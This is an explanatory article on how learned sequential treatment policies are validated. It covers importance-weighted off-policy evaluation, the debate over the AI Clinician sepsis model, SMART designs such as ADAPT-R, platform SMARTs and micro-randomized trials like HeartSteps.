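# Staged Trials for Validating Learned Sequential Decision Policies

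## What is a sequential decision policy, and why are past records not enough to approve one?

A sequential decision policy is a rule that repeatedly picks the next action for the same person or task, based on everything observed so far. An algorithm that adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin through the day follows one. So does an AI customer-service agent that decides, message by message, whether to ask another question, issue a refund or pass the case to a human colleague. Developers now often have a computer learn such policies from data. A learned policy is hard to approve because reviewers can rarely tell from reading it whether people will do better under it, and switching it on for everyone at once to find out would be reckless. In a staged trial, investigators instead let the policy act on a few people first, compare their results with those of people randomly assigned to other care,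 and extend it to more people only after it has met conditions they wrote down beforehand.

Most of the methods come from medicine, where statisticians call a policy that adapts treatment to a patient over time a dynamic treatment regime. Sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, is a convenient example. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) describe this treatment as a series of choices in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Every four hours, doctors choose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. A policy maps the patient's history (all measurements and treatments to date) to one of these actions. A very simple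 policy might start a low dose of vasopressor whenever blood pressure stays below a set level after two rounds of fluid, and otherwise wait.

A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and outcomes for one patient. The value of a policy is the average outcome if the policy were used for everyone in the population. We write this as V(π) = E[R], where π is the policy and R is the total reward over a trajectory that π produces. For sepsis, the reward is usually positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies.

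### Why a sequence is harder to judge than a single choice

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of AI advice in sepsis care, describes how fluid supports a failing circulation at first, but doctors may later have to remove the excess to prevent organ injury. Scoring each dose by the next blood-pressure reading would therefore favor fluid too often. Survival is a better measure, but it is known only at the end, after a dozen or more decisions, and it doesn't show which of them mattered.

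The decisions also depend on one another. A large first dose may be right if the doctor on the next shift watches for overload but wrong if nobody does, so its value depends on the policy that follows it. Choosing the best action at each step in isolation can therefore produce a poor policy.

A subtler problem with the data is that blood pressure at hour four is partly a result of the first dose and partly the reason for the second. An analyst who ignores it will confuse the effect of the second dose with the condition that prompted it, but simply holding it constant in a regression will remove some of the effect of the first dose. Methods for sequences exist largely to solve this problem.

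### What the data would have to satisfy

Statisticians suppose that each patient has a potential outcome for every possible sequence of actions, meaning the outcome the patient would have had under that sequence. In the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, the average stay lasted 13 four-hour intervals. With 25 options at each interval, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences, and we observe the outcome of only one for each patient. The value of a policy is an average over potential outcomes, most of which never occurred, and learning it from data requires three conditions.

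Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the recorded actions. It fails when one label covers different actions. If "a moderate dose of fluid" means a rapid half-litre in one hospital and a slow drip in another, the record does not show the result of any single action. Statisticians usually add the requirement that one patient's treatment does not change another's outcome, which can fail when two patients compete for the same nurse.

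No unmeasured confounding means that, at every decision point, the recorded history contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analysis that leaves out severity can make a helpful drug look harmful. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the record is complete, so someone who knows the disease has to make that case. In the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) call the assumption "rarely true" in this field, partly because a doctor's overall impression of a patient never reaches the database.

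Positivity means that, for any history that can arise under the new policy, the people who generated the data had some chance of taking the action the policy would take. Gottesman and colleagues saw learning algorithms go wrong where this condition failed. Doctors treat nearly all of the sickest sepsis patients aggressively, and many of those patients die anyway. With almost no untreated patients for comparison, the algorithms estimated that minimal treatment might be better and recommended it for the patients in most danger.

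Ordinary medical records guarantee none of these three conditions. Randomization guarantees two of them, no unmeasured confounding and positivity, at the decisions where it is used. When the action is chosen at random, nothing about the patient, recorded or not, can have influenced the choice. The protocol also gives every available option a known probability above zero. Randomization does not guarantee consistency, which depends on how exactly the investigators specify each action and on whether hospitals later deliver the same thing.

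### Estimating one policy from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from data collected under another. The standard tool is importance weighting, which gives some trajectories more weight than others so that the old data resemble what the new policy would have produced.

Take a patient with two decision points. At the first, the doctors gave the dose that the new policy recommends, as they do for half of the patients with that history. At the second they again happened to agree with the policy, which they do one time in five. The chance of both choices was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 under the doctors, and under the new policy it would have been 1. The analyst therefore counts this patient ten times, to stand in for the nine similar patients whom the doctors steered elsewhere. A patient who received any dose that the policy would not have given counts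 zero times. In general, for patient i,

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

where aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ the history up to that point, and N the number of patients. The conditions are visible in the formula. If the old policy never took an action, the denominator is zero and no patient exists to count. If the doctors acted on something outside the record, the probabilities in the denominator are wrong, and so are all the weights.

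Even when the conditions hold, the method can fail simply because each patient's treatment involves many decisions. Suppose that a clinic makes ten two-way decisions per patient and settles each by tossing a fair coin. Confounding is impossible, and every option has a probability of one half. If the target policy chooses exactly one option at each step, the tosses match it at all ten steps with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each matching trajectory gets a weight of 1,024, and every other trajectory gets zero. About ten of 10,000 patients would match, and with only 1,000 patients there is a 38 percent chance that none would.

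Analysts measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give the same precision. Here it is ten. If 80 percent of people survive under the target policy, a trial that treated 10,000 people with it would estimate survival with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The ten matching records give a standard error of about 13 points under weighted importance sampling, a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This lowers the variance but introduces some bias. The plain formula gives a standard error of about 29 points. To collect 400 matching patients, the clinic would have to toss its coins for about 410,000 patients.

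The table gives the expected number of patients, out of 10,000, whose whole trajectory matches a fixed policy.

| Decisions per patient | Old policy agrees half the time at each step | Old policy agrees nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 313 | 5,905 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,487 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1,216 |

Analysts can evaluate a policy that nearly copies current practice, as the right-hand column shows, but such a policy has less room to improve on that practice. Other remedies are also partial. When a meaningful outcome follows every step, as blood sugar does in diabetes, analysts can use trajectories that match the policy for only part of their length. They can also fill the gaps with a model of how patients respond, but this brings the model's errors into the evaluation.

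Real records have much the same problem as the coin-flip clinic. Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy on part of a database of 19,275 intensive-care patients and held back 3,855 for testing. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 had a weight above zero. Their stays were also short, at 3.7 intervals compared with the usual 13. When the researchers evaluated a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, the number with a weight above zero rose only to 167.

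With so few patients left, the estimate depends heavily on who they are. One of the estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. The only patients who match that policy are those whom doctors left untreated, and doctors leave people untreated because they are not very ill.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned policy for sepsis is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, a team centered on Imperial College London, presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). They started with the records of 17,083 patients in one Boston teaching hospital, cut each patient's stay into 4-hour blocks, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 states, each a group of similar measurements. They used four-fifths of the patients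 to estimate how often each of the 25 actions led from one state to another, then computed the policy that would maximize survival if those estimates were right. They repeated this 500 times with different clusterings and used the remaining fifth of the patients to choose the version whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. Then they tested that version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

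Weighted importance sampling gave a median estimated value of 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI policy, on a scale from −100 (death) to +100 (survival). The paper described the value of the AI's choices as "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and the policy would have given them 30 percent of the time.

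Readers should have doubted a gain as large as the one claimed. Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 22 percent and 84.5 to about 8 percent. No drug reduces sepsis mortality by anything like that much, and the same paper notes that efforts to develop new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had uniformly failed. The finding about matching doses is also weaker than it looks. Months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, had plotted mortality against distance from the recommended dose for a very similar sepsis system. They got the same U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths near zero distance, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the distance from almost any modest recommended dose tends to increase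 with the severity of illness.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the evaluation in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed to a chart in the original paper in which a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance weighting gives almost no weight to difficult patients whom the AI would have treated differently, while the doctors' score includes every death. They also objected to the 4-hour blocks, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor starts a vasopressor, all within one block. The summary then shows normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and an algorithm may learn to associate the two.

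Jeter and colleagues had less success with their own reconstruction, which used 1-hour blocks and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They showed one patient for whom it recommended no treatment through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) fairly answered that this was a different model on a different population, and that one patient's trajectory proves little.

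Their answer about the no-drug policy was less reassuring. They wrote that the estimate for that policy is misleading because the weighting keeps only the healthiest patients, whereas the AI policy recommends a lot of vasopressor, so the same bias cannot explain its score. That rules out one distortion, but the patients who happened to match the AI policy may still have been unusual in some other way, and they concede that little can be inferred where the AI and the doctors disagree. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of doctors had taken the recommended action. This is decent evidence of positivity for one decision but weak evidence for a sequence, because three successive actions that doctors each choose 5 percent of the time occur together in about one trajectory in 8,000.

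Neither side thought the system was fit for use on patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready as a medical device". In the 2018 paper, they had already asked for prospective evaluation, which means testing on new patients as they arrive.

Later work from the same group, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), defined four hazardous decisions with the help of clinical experts, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Doctors had made one of the four in 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decision points. The original AI Clinician recommended them 20,079 times. Adding a penalty for these decisions to the reward and retraining the policy reduced the count to 18,929, 12 percent below the doctors' count. Some of the doctors' "unsafe" choices were probably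 deliberate, since patients with certain brain hemorrhages need high blood pressure and the exclusion criteria had missed some dying patients. The study did not assess what happened to patients after such decisions, and it describes its approach as necessary but not sufficient.

Two further experiments examined how doctors respond to AI advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors written cases and found that seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour. The experiment could not show whether the new doses were better. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 physicians in a mock ward with a patient mannequin. The physicians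 said they would stop 83 percent of unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of safe ones. Researchers had written all the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, so the result measures how well doctors catch gross errors. Some physicians who did not stop an unsafe recommendation asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have caught more of the errors.

The Imperial group planned to work up to a patient trial in steps. *AI Clinician XP2*, MedPath's copy of the trial registration, describes an earlier study, XP1, in which the system ran in shadow mode on batches of patient data and off-duty doctors reviewed its output. XP2 was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with a target of 64 participants, to learn whether it worked reliably and whether doctors agreed with it. This observational feasibility study was meant to prepare for a large randomized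 trial of patient outcomes. Another copy of the registration, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study's status as unknown and its last update as February 2023. In May 2026, nearly eight years after the original paper, Nguyen and colleagues still named the lack of prospective randomized trials as a major barrier to using "AI clinicians".

### What records and simulators are good for

A favorable average can hide weaker results for some patients, as it did with a more recent sepsis model unrelated to the AI Clinician. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated the model on 6,928 patients not used in its training. Weighted importance sampling put its value 2.97 points above the doctors', with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.22 to 4.61. Among patients for whom the range of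 viable treatments varied widely, the estimate fell to 1.43 points below the doctors'. That deficit could have been chance, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant. The researchers then gave 228 physicians a set of complex written cases graded by a panel of five experts. Unaided, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time, while always following the model's single recommendation would have scored 31.8 percent.

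Physicians who saw that recommendation scored 56.3 percent, because many of them improved on bad advice. The gain over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the scores are expert grades rather than patient outcomes. Still, the experiment shows a problem that a better estimator cannot solve. A hospital that adopts such a system will run a new policy made up of the algorithm and the doctors who react to it, and records from before the system arrived contain no trajectories under that policy.

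Simulators built from the same records have the same gaps. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues used the AI Clinician's transition model to generate 2.5 million virtual patients, and got a mortality of 22.47 percent against an actual 22.5 percent. Because the virtual patients received what the doctors would have given them, the match shows that the model can reproduce the past under the doctors' policy, but it is very little evidence about actions the doctors rarely took. A simulator based on independent physiological knowledge, like those for insulin dosing, deserves more trust, though it can also be wrong about people outside the conditions its builders studied.

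Records and simulators are much better for rejecting policies than for approving them, because an analyst can reject a policy for a single clear defect but can approve one only if all the conditions hold across whole trajectories. If a policy withholds treatment from patients in deep shock, the analyst can return it to its developers without estimating its value. Gottesman and colleagues found another defect by inspection. An algorithm that could control only intubation ordered it far too often, apparently because it had identified patients who needed help and had no other treatment available. They also retrained a simple sepsis policy on the same data from different random starting points, and found that its recommendations agreed with those of the first run only 26 percent of the time. A developer can run that test in an afternoon, and a policy that fails it should not be used on patients.

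For the remaining candidates, Gottesman and colleagues advise staying with actions that doctors have actually taken, checking how many patients each estimate mostly depends on, and looking for small changes to existing practice that seem worth exploring. They also suggest policies that leave two or three acceptable options open at each step, which keeps far more of the old data usable and leaves the doctor some choice. Researchers can use past records in this way to narrow thousands of conceivable policies to a handful that differ at a few important decisions, few enough to randomize in a trial.

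## How does a trial that randomizes repeatedly compare whole policies?

Once researchers have a few candidate policies that differ at two or three important decisions, they can compare them in a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial, or SMART. They randomize each participant at the start of treatment, then randomize some or all participants again at later decision points, usually depending on how they have done so far. Each candidate policy then has a group of participants who followed it by chance rather than because a doctor thought it suited them.

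Doctors at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started a trial like this in prostate cancer in 1998. The statisticians Philip Lavori and Ree Dawson developed the general idea for chronic illness. Lavori and Dawson (2004) wrote in *Dynamic treatment regimes* that such illness calls for rules for choosing each new treatment based on the history of response to earlier ones. Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, credited them with proposing the design, explained why simpler trials can mislead, and supplied a standard analysis. "Adaptive" in that title describes the treatment, but investigators normally set the trial's options and probabilities before anyone enrolls.

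### A two-stage example

Murphy's running example concerns people with alcohol dependence who have just finished an intensive outpatient program. A simplified version has four steps:

1. Investigators toss a fair coin to give each person either medication with light counseling (A) or intensive cognitive behavioral therapy (B).
2. Clinicians record heavy drinking for two months. People who stay below a threshold count as responders, and everyone else counts as a non-responder.
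3. Responders move to a maintenance treatment. Non-responders face a second coin toss, which either switches them to the other first treatment (C) or steps them up to both treatments plus a motivational program (D).
4. One year after the start, investigators measure how everyone has done.

The design contains four embedded regimes, meaning policies that some participants follow simply because of how the trial works.

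| Embedded regime | First treatment | If the person responds | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-C | Medication | Maintenance | Switch to therapy |
| A-D | Medication | Maintenance | Step up |
| B-C | Therapy | Maintenance | Switch to medication |
| B-D | Therapy | Maintenance | Step up |

A regime specifies what to do whether or not a person responds to the first treatment, but each person follows only one of those paths. Someone who responds to medication has followed both A-C and A-D, which differ only in the treatment for nonresponders, so investigators count that person toward both.

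Every randomization has to be ethical for the patients, so some diseases can't be studied this way. Thall (2014), in *SMART Design, Conduct, and Analysis in Oncology*, counts 288 possible combinations of chemotherapy, radiation and surgery for esophageal cancer, of which doctors have used only about 80. Doctors treating this cancer follow well-established rules at each step and consider it unethical or infeasible to choose treatments at random.

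### Why separate trials can choose the wrong sequence

A more conventional plan would be to find the best first treatment in one trial, then run another among people whom it failed to find the best second treatment. Thall, a statistician who worked on the prostate cancer trial, shows how this goes wrong with an invented cancer example. Chemotherapy *a* produces a response in 60 percent of patients and chemotherapy *b* in 50 percent, so *a* wins the first trial. But *a* is so aggressive that patients who fail on it are too weak for a full dose of anything else, and a second drug, *c*, then works in only 10 percent of them. After *b*, it works in 50 percent. The overall success rates are

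*a* then *c*: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64 percent

*b* then *c*: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 75 percent

Thall thinks many oncologists make the mistake of starting with a treatment like *a*. Delayed effects can also be helpful. Murphy suggests that people who learn to use counseling during cognitive behavioral therapy may benefit more from later counseling, which would make therapy the better first treatment even if medication had the same response rate.

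A first treatment can also change which second treatment is best without having a lasting effect on anyone, because it changes who is left among the non-responders. In Murphy's numerical example, half of the participants lead highly structured lives and half lead chaotic ones, and the clinicians don't know who is in which group. Among non-responders with structured lives, stepping up treatment leads to abstinence on 30 percent of days and switching leads to 20 percent. Among those with chaotic lives, the figures are 10 and 15 percent. These figures are the same whichever treatment came first.

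Medication fails 30 percent of people in both the structured and chaotic groups. Therapy fails 10 percent of the structured group and 50 percent of the chaotic group, which also comes to 30 percent overall, so a trial of first treatments would find no difference in response. But five out of six people whom therapy failed lead chaotic lives, compared with half of those whom medication failed, so the better second treatment differs. Stepping up is better after medication (20 percent of days against 17.5 for switching), and switching is better after therapy (15.8 percent against 13.3 for stepping up). Investigators who studied second treatments only in people whom medication had failed would give the wrong advice to people whom therapy had failed.

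*Smoking Cessation After Initial Treatment Failure With Varenicline or Nicotine Replacement* (2024) reports a similar result from a real trial of 490 smokers. Participants started on either varenicline, a drug that helps people quit, or a nicotine patch with lozenges. After six weeks, investigators re-randomized those still smoking to continue, switch or take a higher dose. Among people who had not quit on nicotine replacement, 14 percent of those who switched to varenicline were abstinent at week 12, and those who took a higher dose of nicotine replacement did equally well. Among people who had not quit on varenicline, none of the 41 who switched to nicotine replacement were abstinent, compared with 20 percent of the 39 who took more varenicline.

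The same trial gives weaker evidence about continuing the initial treatment, which seemed to do poorly for both nicotine replacement and varenicline. The investigators included people who never returned for the second randomization in the groups that continued. These people made up 40 of the 90 counted as continuing nicotine replacement and 35 of the 77 counted as continuing varenicline. People who stop coming to a clinic are probably less likely to quit smoking, so continuing may be better than it looks. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between switching treatments and raising the dose.

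### Estimating the value of an embedded regime

Suppose 400 people join the alcohol trial, 200 of them start on medication, and 80 of those respond. The second coin toss sends 60 of the 120 non-responders to C and 60 to D. After a year, 70 percent of the responders and 30 percent of the non-responders who got C are doing well.

These two groups, 140 people in all, followed regime A-C. Their plain average is (56 + 18) / 140, or 53 percent. This is too high because non-responders are 60 percent of the people who start on medication but only 43 percent of these 140 people. The trial randomly assigned the other half of the non-responders to D, while every responder stayed in the A-C group.

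Inverse probability weighting corrects the imbalance by weighting each person by 1/p, where p is the probability of the random assignments that kept that person on the regime. For a responder, only the first assignment had to match the regime, so p is 1/2 and the weight is 2. For a non-responder who got C, both assignments had to match, so p is 1/4 and the weight is 4.

| Group | People | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted successes |
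|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responders to A | 80 | 2 | 160 | 112 |
| Non-responders to A who got C | 60 | 4 | 240 | 72 |
| Total | 140 | | 400 | 184 |

The estimated value of A-C is 184 / 400 = 46 percent.

This is weighted importance sampling with probabilities that the investigators set. The weights stay small because a participant has to match the regime at no more than two random choices. The effective sample size here is 125 out of 400, and the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if all 400 people had followed A-C.

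Regimes that begin with the same treatment share their responders, so any difference between them comes from the non-responders. If 40 percent of those who got D were doing well, the value of A-D would be 52 percent. D's ten-point advantage among non-responders becomes a six-point advantage for the regime, because only 60 percent of people are non-responders.

Murphy recommends making the main comparison between whole regimes that begin with different treatments. She warns that if investigators ignore the second stage and compare everyone who started on A with everyone who started on B, the result depends on how the trial splits non-responders between C and D. With an even split, the average for people who start on A is 49 percent. If the investigators had sent 90 percent of non-responders to C, it would have been 47 percent, even with no change to A.

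### A completed SMART: keeping people in HIV care

*Adaptive Strategies for Retention in Care among Persons Living with HIV* (Geng, Odeny and colleagues, 2023) reports ADAPT-R, a trial that compared 15 embedded regimes at five clinics in Kenya. The investigators randomized 1,809 adults who had recently started HIV treatment to standard education and counseling, weekly text messages, or a cash payment of about three US dollars for each visit made on time.

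Anyone who was at least 14 days late for an appointment in the first year counted as having lapsed, and the investigators randomized that person again. They assigned each person to the clinic's ordinary outreach, text messages plus cash, or a peer navigator, a lay health worker who helps a patient deal with whatever is keeping them away. They also randomized people who went a year on text messages or cash without a lapse to either continue or stop. Neither staff nor participants knew a person's second assignment until that person qualified for it, so it couldn't affect how anyone behaved beforehand.

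Cash was the best first step, keeping 79.7 percent of people in care in the first year, compared with 71.7 percent for text messages and 70.7 percent for standard care. But when the investigators stopped paying people who had done well on cash, only 60.3 percent stayed in care for another year without a lapse, compared with 83.5 percent of those they kept paying. Stopping the text messages made no clear difference.

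After a lapse, navigators and the combination of texts and cash each brought about 69 percent of people back, compared with 56 percent for ordinary outreach. Treatment success mostly meant having the virus under control two years after enrollment. Navigators raised it by 21.6 percentage points over ordinary outreach, but texts plus cash raised it by only 6.8 points, an estimate compatible with no effect.

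The table compares some of the whole strategies with standard care followed by ordinary outreach. Differences are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Strategy | Share of two years spent in care | Treatment success |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, navigator after a lapse, otherwise keep paying | +7.2 (3.7 to 10.7) | +8.2 (2.2 to 14.2) |
| Texts, texts plus cash after a lapse, otherwise keep texting | +4.4 (0.6 to 8.2) | +2.9 (−3.6 to 9.5) |
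| Standard care, navigator after a lapse | +4.1 (1.2 to 6.9) | +4.3 (−0.2 to 8.8) |
| Cash for a year, ordinary outreach after a lapse, otherwise stop paying | +2.2 (−1.4 to 5.9) | −2.0 (−8.2 to 4.2) |

The best and worst strategies in this table both begin with cash. A one-year trial of first treatments would have supported cash but would not have shown that a clinic could lose most of the benefit by withdrawing it. Geng and colleagues concluded that the best approach was to start with cash or text messages, continue that treatment for people who stay in care, and send a navigator to those who lapse.

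The researchers had planned five of the comparisons with standard care in advance, including the first, second and fourth rows of the table. They chose the third row after seeing data, and they didn't widen any intervals to allow for the number of comparisons. They also changed the main outcome for whole strategies midway through the trial, from viral suppression to time in care, because Kenyan clinics had changed how they monitored and treated the virus. The large effect of stopping cash is easier to trust than the exact ranking of the better strategies.

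The analysis used targeted maximum likelihood estimation instead of the simple weights above. Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues (2022) explain in *Efficient and Robust Approaches for Analysis of SMARTs* that weighting alone makes little use of what investigators know about each participant. Their method predicts outcomes from characteristics such as age and immune-cell count, then corrects the predictions using the randomization probabilities. A poor prediction model reduces precision but doesn't bias the result, provided that those probabilities are right and the analysis handles missing outcomes correctly. The method gave substantially more precise estimates than weighting in both simulations and the ADAPT-R data.

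No estimator can make up for an incomplete description of the policy. In the Houston prostate cancer trial, 47 of the 150 men didn't finish treatment as the protocol specified, and the first analyses treated them all as dropouts. When Thall later asked the lead oncologist why each man had left, he learned that doctors had stopped treatment in 35 cases because the cancer was progressing or the side effects were severe. This was such ordinary practice that nobody had thought to write it into the protocol. The men had followed a sensible policy that the protocol didn't describe, so Thall and colleagues had to redefine the regimes and analyze the trial again. Developers of a learned policy should write down when a doctor may override it and what happens next.

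### Building a policy and confirming one

Investigators can use a SMART to build a policy as well as to compare policies they wrote in advance. Murphy describes how to do this by working backward from the last decision. For each history h that a person might have at the second decision, the analyst finds the treatment a₂ with the best expected outcome Y:

V₂(h) = max over a₂ of E[Y | h, a₂]

The analyst then picks the first treatment a₁ with the highest average V₂(h), which scores each first treatment as if the best follow-up came next. In the alcohol example, D is the better choice after medication fails, so medication scores 52 percent rather than the 49 percent that participants averaged across both follow-ups. Besides response, the history can include other information, such as whether the person took the medication as prescribed.

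The resulting policy is a strong candidate, but its estimated value is probably too high. If four regimes were equally good and each had an independent estimate with a standard error of 4.4 points, the highest estimate would exceed the true value by about 4.5 points on average. The bias is somewhat smaller when regimes share participants, and it can be larger when an algorithm searches thousands of possible rules. Murphy also suggests tolerating more false positives than usual in a SMART and doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, because missing a good option at this stage is worse than keeping a bad one. Those standards are reasonable while a policy is being built, but they are too lenient for deciding whether to approve it.

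Murphy therefore expects a confirmatory trial to follow, in which investigators fix the policy and randomize each person once, either to that policy or to usual practice. They don't need weights, because the difference between the two groups' average outcomes directly estimates the difference in value. However many decisions the policy involves, a trial that randomizes 10,000 people once assigns 5,000 of them to the policy for its whole length. The results also include the effects of any unexpected ways doctors react to an algorithm's advice.

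A confirmatory trial can't show which of the policy's decisions produced the effect, and the developers can't retrain the policy halfway through without making it unclear which version the trial tested. Some programs plan both kinds of trial from the start. *Recruitment Strategies and the Retention of Obese Urban Racial/Ethnic Minority Adolescents* describes FIT Families, a weight-loss SMART for African American teenagers, whose investigators planned to develop a policy and then evaluate it in a separate randomized trial.

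The choice between a SMART and a confirmatory trial depends on what is still uncertain. The University of Michigan's d3center, in *When should I use a SMART design*, recommends considering a SMART when researchers are developing a policy and have open questions at two or more decision points. If only one decision is in doubt, they can randomize at that point alone. A developer who already has a finished policy, such as an insulin algorithm trained on past records, usually needs a confirmatory trial rather than a SMART. The two purposes can overlap. In ADAPT-R, one regime was standard care throughout, and comparisons against it were planned in advance, so the results are much closer to confirmation than results for the winner of an open-ended search would be.

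### Testing a learned policy that the trial did not include

Data from a completed SMART can also be used to evaluate a different policy proposed later. For example, an algorithm might start everyone in the alcohol trial on medication, then switch treatment for non-responders who often missed doses and step it up for the rest. Although nobody in the trial was assigned to this policy, each non-responder had a one-half chance of being randomized to the treatment it would choose. About 60 of the 120 non-responders to medication will therefore match the policy, and the analyst can apply the same weights of two and four as before. The expected number of matches depends on how many random assignments must match the policy, not on how complicated its rule is.

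This works best if the original investigators planned for it. Murphy advises them to record a lot about each participant, including craving, stress and side effects, but to restrict treatment options only for ethical, scientific or practical reasons. If the investigators had offered different options to people who missed doses, every policy in the data would treat those people differently, and nobody could find out whether that was a good idea.

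A SMART provides no direct evidence about actions it never randomized. All responders in the alcohol trial got the same maintenance treatment, so an analyst can't evaluate a policy that would give some of them less. ADAPT-R can't show what would happen if clinics assigned navigators from the first day, a limitation that Geng and colleagues point out. The trial's decision times also have to match the policy's. A trial that randomized sepsis patients twice to more or less vasopressor could test the AI Clinician's broad tendency to favor vasopressors, but not a policy that picks among 25 actions every four hours.

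The policy also must not be derived from the data used to test it. A policy learned from all 400 participants will partly reflect chance differences among them, so its estimated value in those same people will be inflated. Analysts can hold back part of the sample for testing, but few SMARTs are large enough for this to give a precise estimate, so a good result is a reason to run a confirmatory trial.

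### Adding treatments while the trial runs

SMARTs often take longer than ordinary trials, and a promising new treatment may appear before they finish. Platform trials let investigators add treatments to a running study under rules set in advance. Wang, Bose and colleagues (2026) combine the two designs in *Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments*.

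One example is SNAP, a trial of treatments for bloodstream infections with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. SNAP re-randomizes the patients who are doing well to either stay on standard care or switch to oral antibiotics, while the others continue standard care. A simplified version with two first treatments has four embedded regimes, and adding a third first treatment midway raises the number to six.

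Including patients who enrolled before the addition can bias the comparison. Suppose the original regimes succeeded in 46 percent of the 200 patients enrolled before the addition and 52 percent of the 200 enrolled after it, because nursing care had improved. Pooling both groups gives 49 percent, so a new regime that also succeeded in 52 percent of patients would look three points better than the original ones even though it was no better. Using only patients who enrolled after the addition avoids this bias but discards half of the data on the original regimes.

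Wang and colleagues propose a compromise that models how patients respond and what outcomes follow, using data from earlier patients as prior information for later ones. Some versions give the earlier data less weight when the two groups' results differ. They tested several versions in simulations and demonstrated the method on SNAP. They knew of no previous method for comparing whole regimes when treatments are added to a SMART partway through, and analyses of existing platform trials that re-randomize patients mainly treat each stage separately. For deciding whether to approve a policy, comparing people who enrolled during the same period is still the safer main analysis because it doesn't depend on a model of how care changed over time.

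## How can a policy be tested when it makes many decisions?

A SMART suits policies with two or three decision points but becomes impractical with dozens. If every stage offers two options, each extra stage doubles the number of treatment sequences. Twelve stages give 4,096 sequences, so a trial of 1,000 people could not place even one person on each. A phone app that decides whether to send a message five times a day for six weeks makes 210 decisions per person. Weighting doesn't solve the problem because, as in the coin-flip clinic, almost nobody would match a given policy at every step.

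Researchers who develop such apps therefore test whether one action, taken at one moment, improves what happens soon afterward, rather than comparing whole policies. In *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015), Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed doing this by randomizing the action at every decision point for each person, often hundreds of times. Developers use the results to decide which actions a policy should include and when it should take them. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) class the micro-randomized trial as exploratory, like the SMART.

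### The parts of a micro-randomized trial

HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk, was the first worked example. Klasnja and colleagues began by choosing decision points, the moments when the app might send a walking suggestion. They planned five a day, at times such as lunch and the evening commute when their earlier data showed that people had regular chances to be active. This came to 210 decision points per person over 42 days. Each evening the app also randomized whether to ask people to plan the next day's activity.

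People are available at a decision point if the action would be safe and sensible at that moment. HeartSteps sends nothing to people who are driving or already walking, or who have snoozed the app. It randomizes only those who are available and records who is not, because the trial provides no evidence about moments when people are unavailable.

The assignment probability is the chance of assigning each option at a decision point. Equal probabilities usually give the most precise comparison, but investigators may prefer to send fewer messages if people find them annoying. Klasnja and colleagues planned to send suggestions 40 percent of the time, or about two a day. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) reports that the probability was 60 percent when the trial ran. The probability can also depend on a person's history, and a learning algorithm can update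 it during the trial, as one did in the Oralytics study of toothbrushing prompts. Investigators need to record the probability used at each decision.

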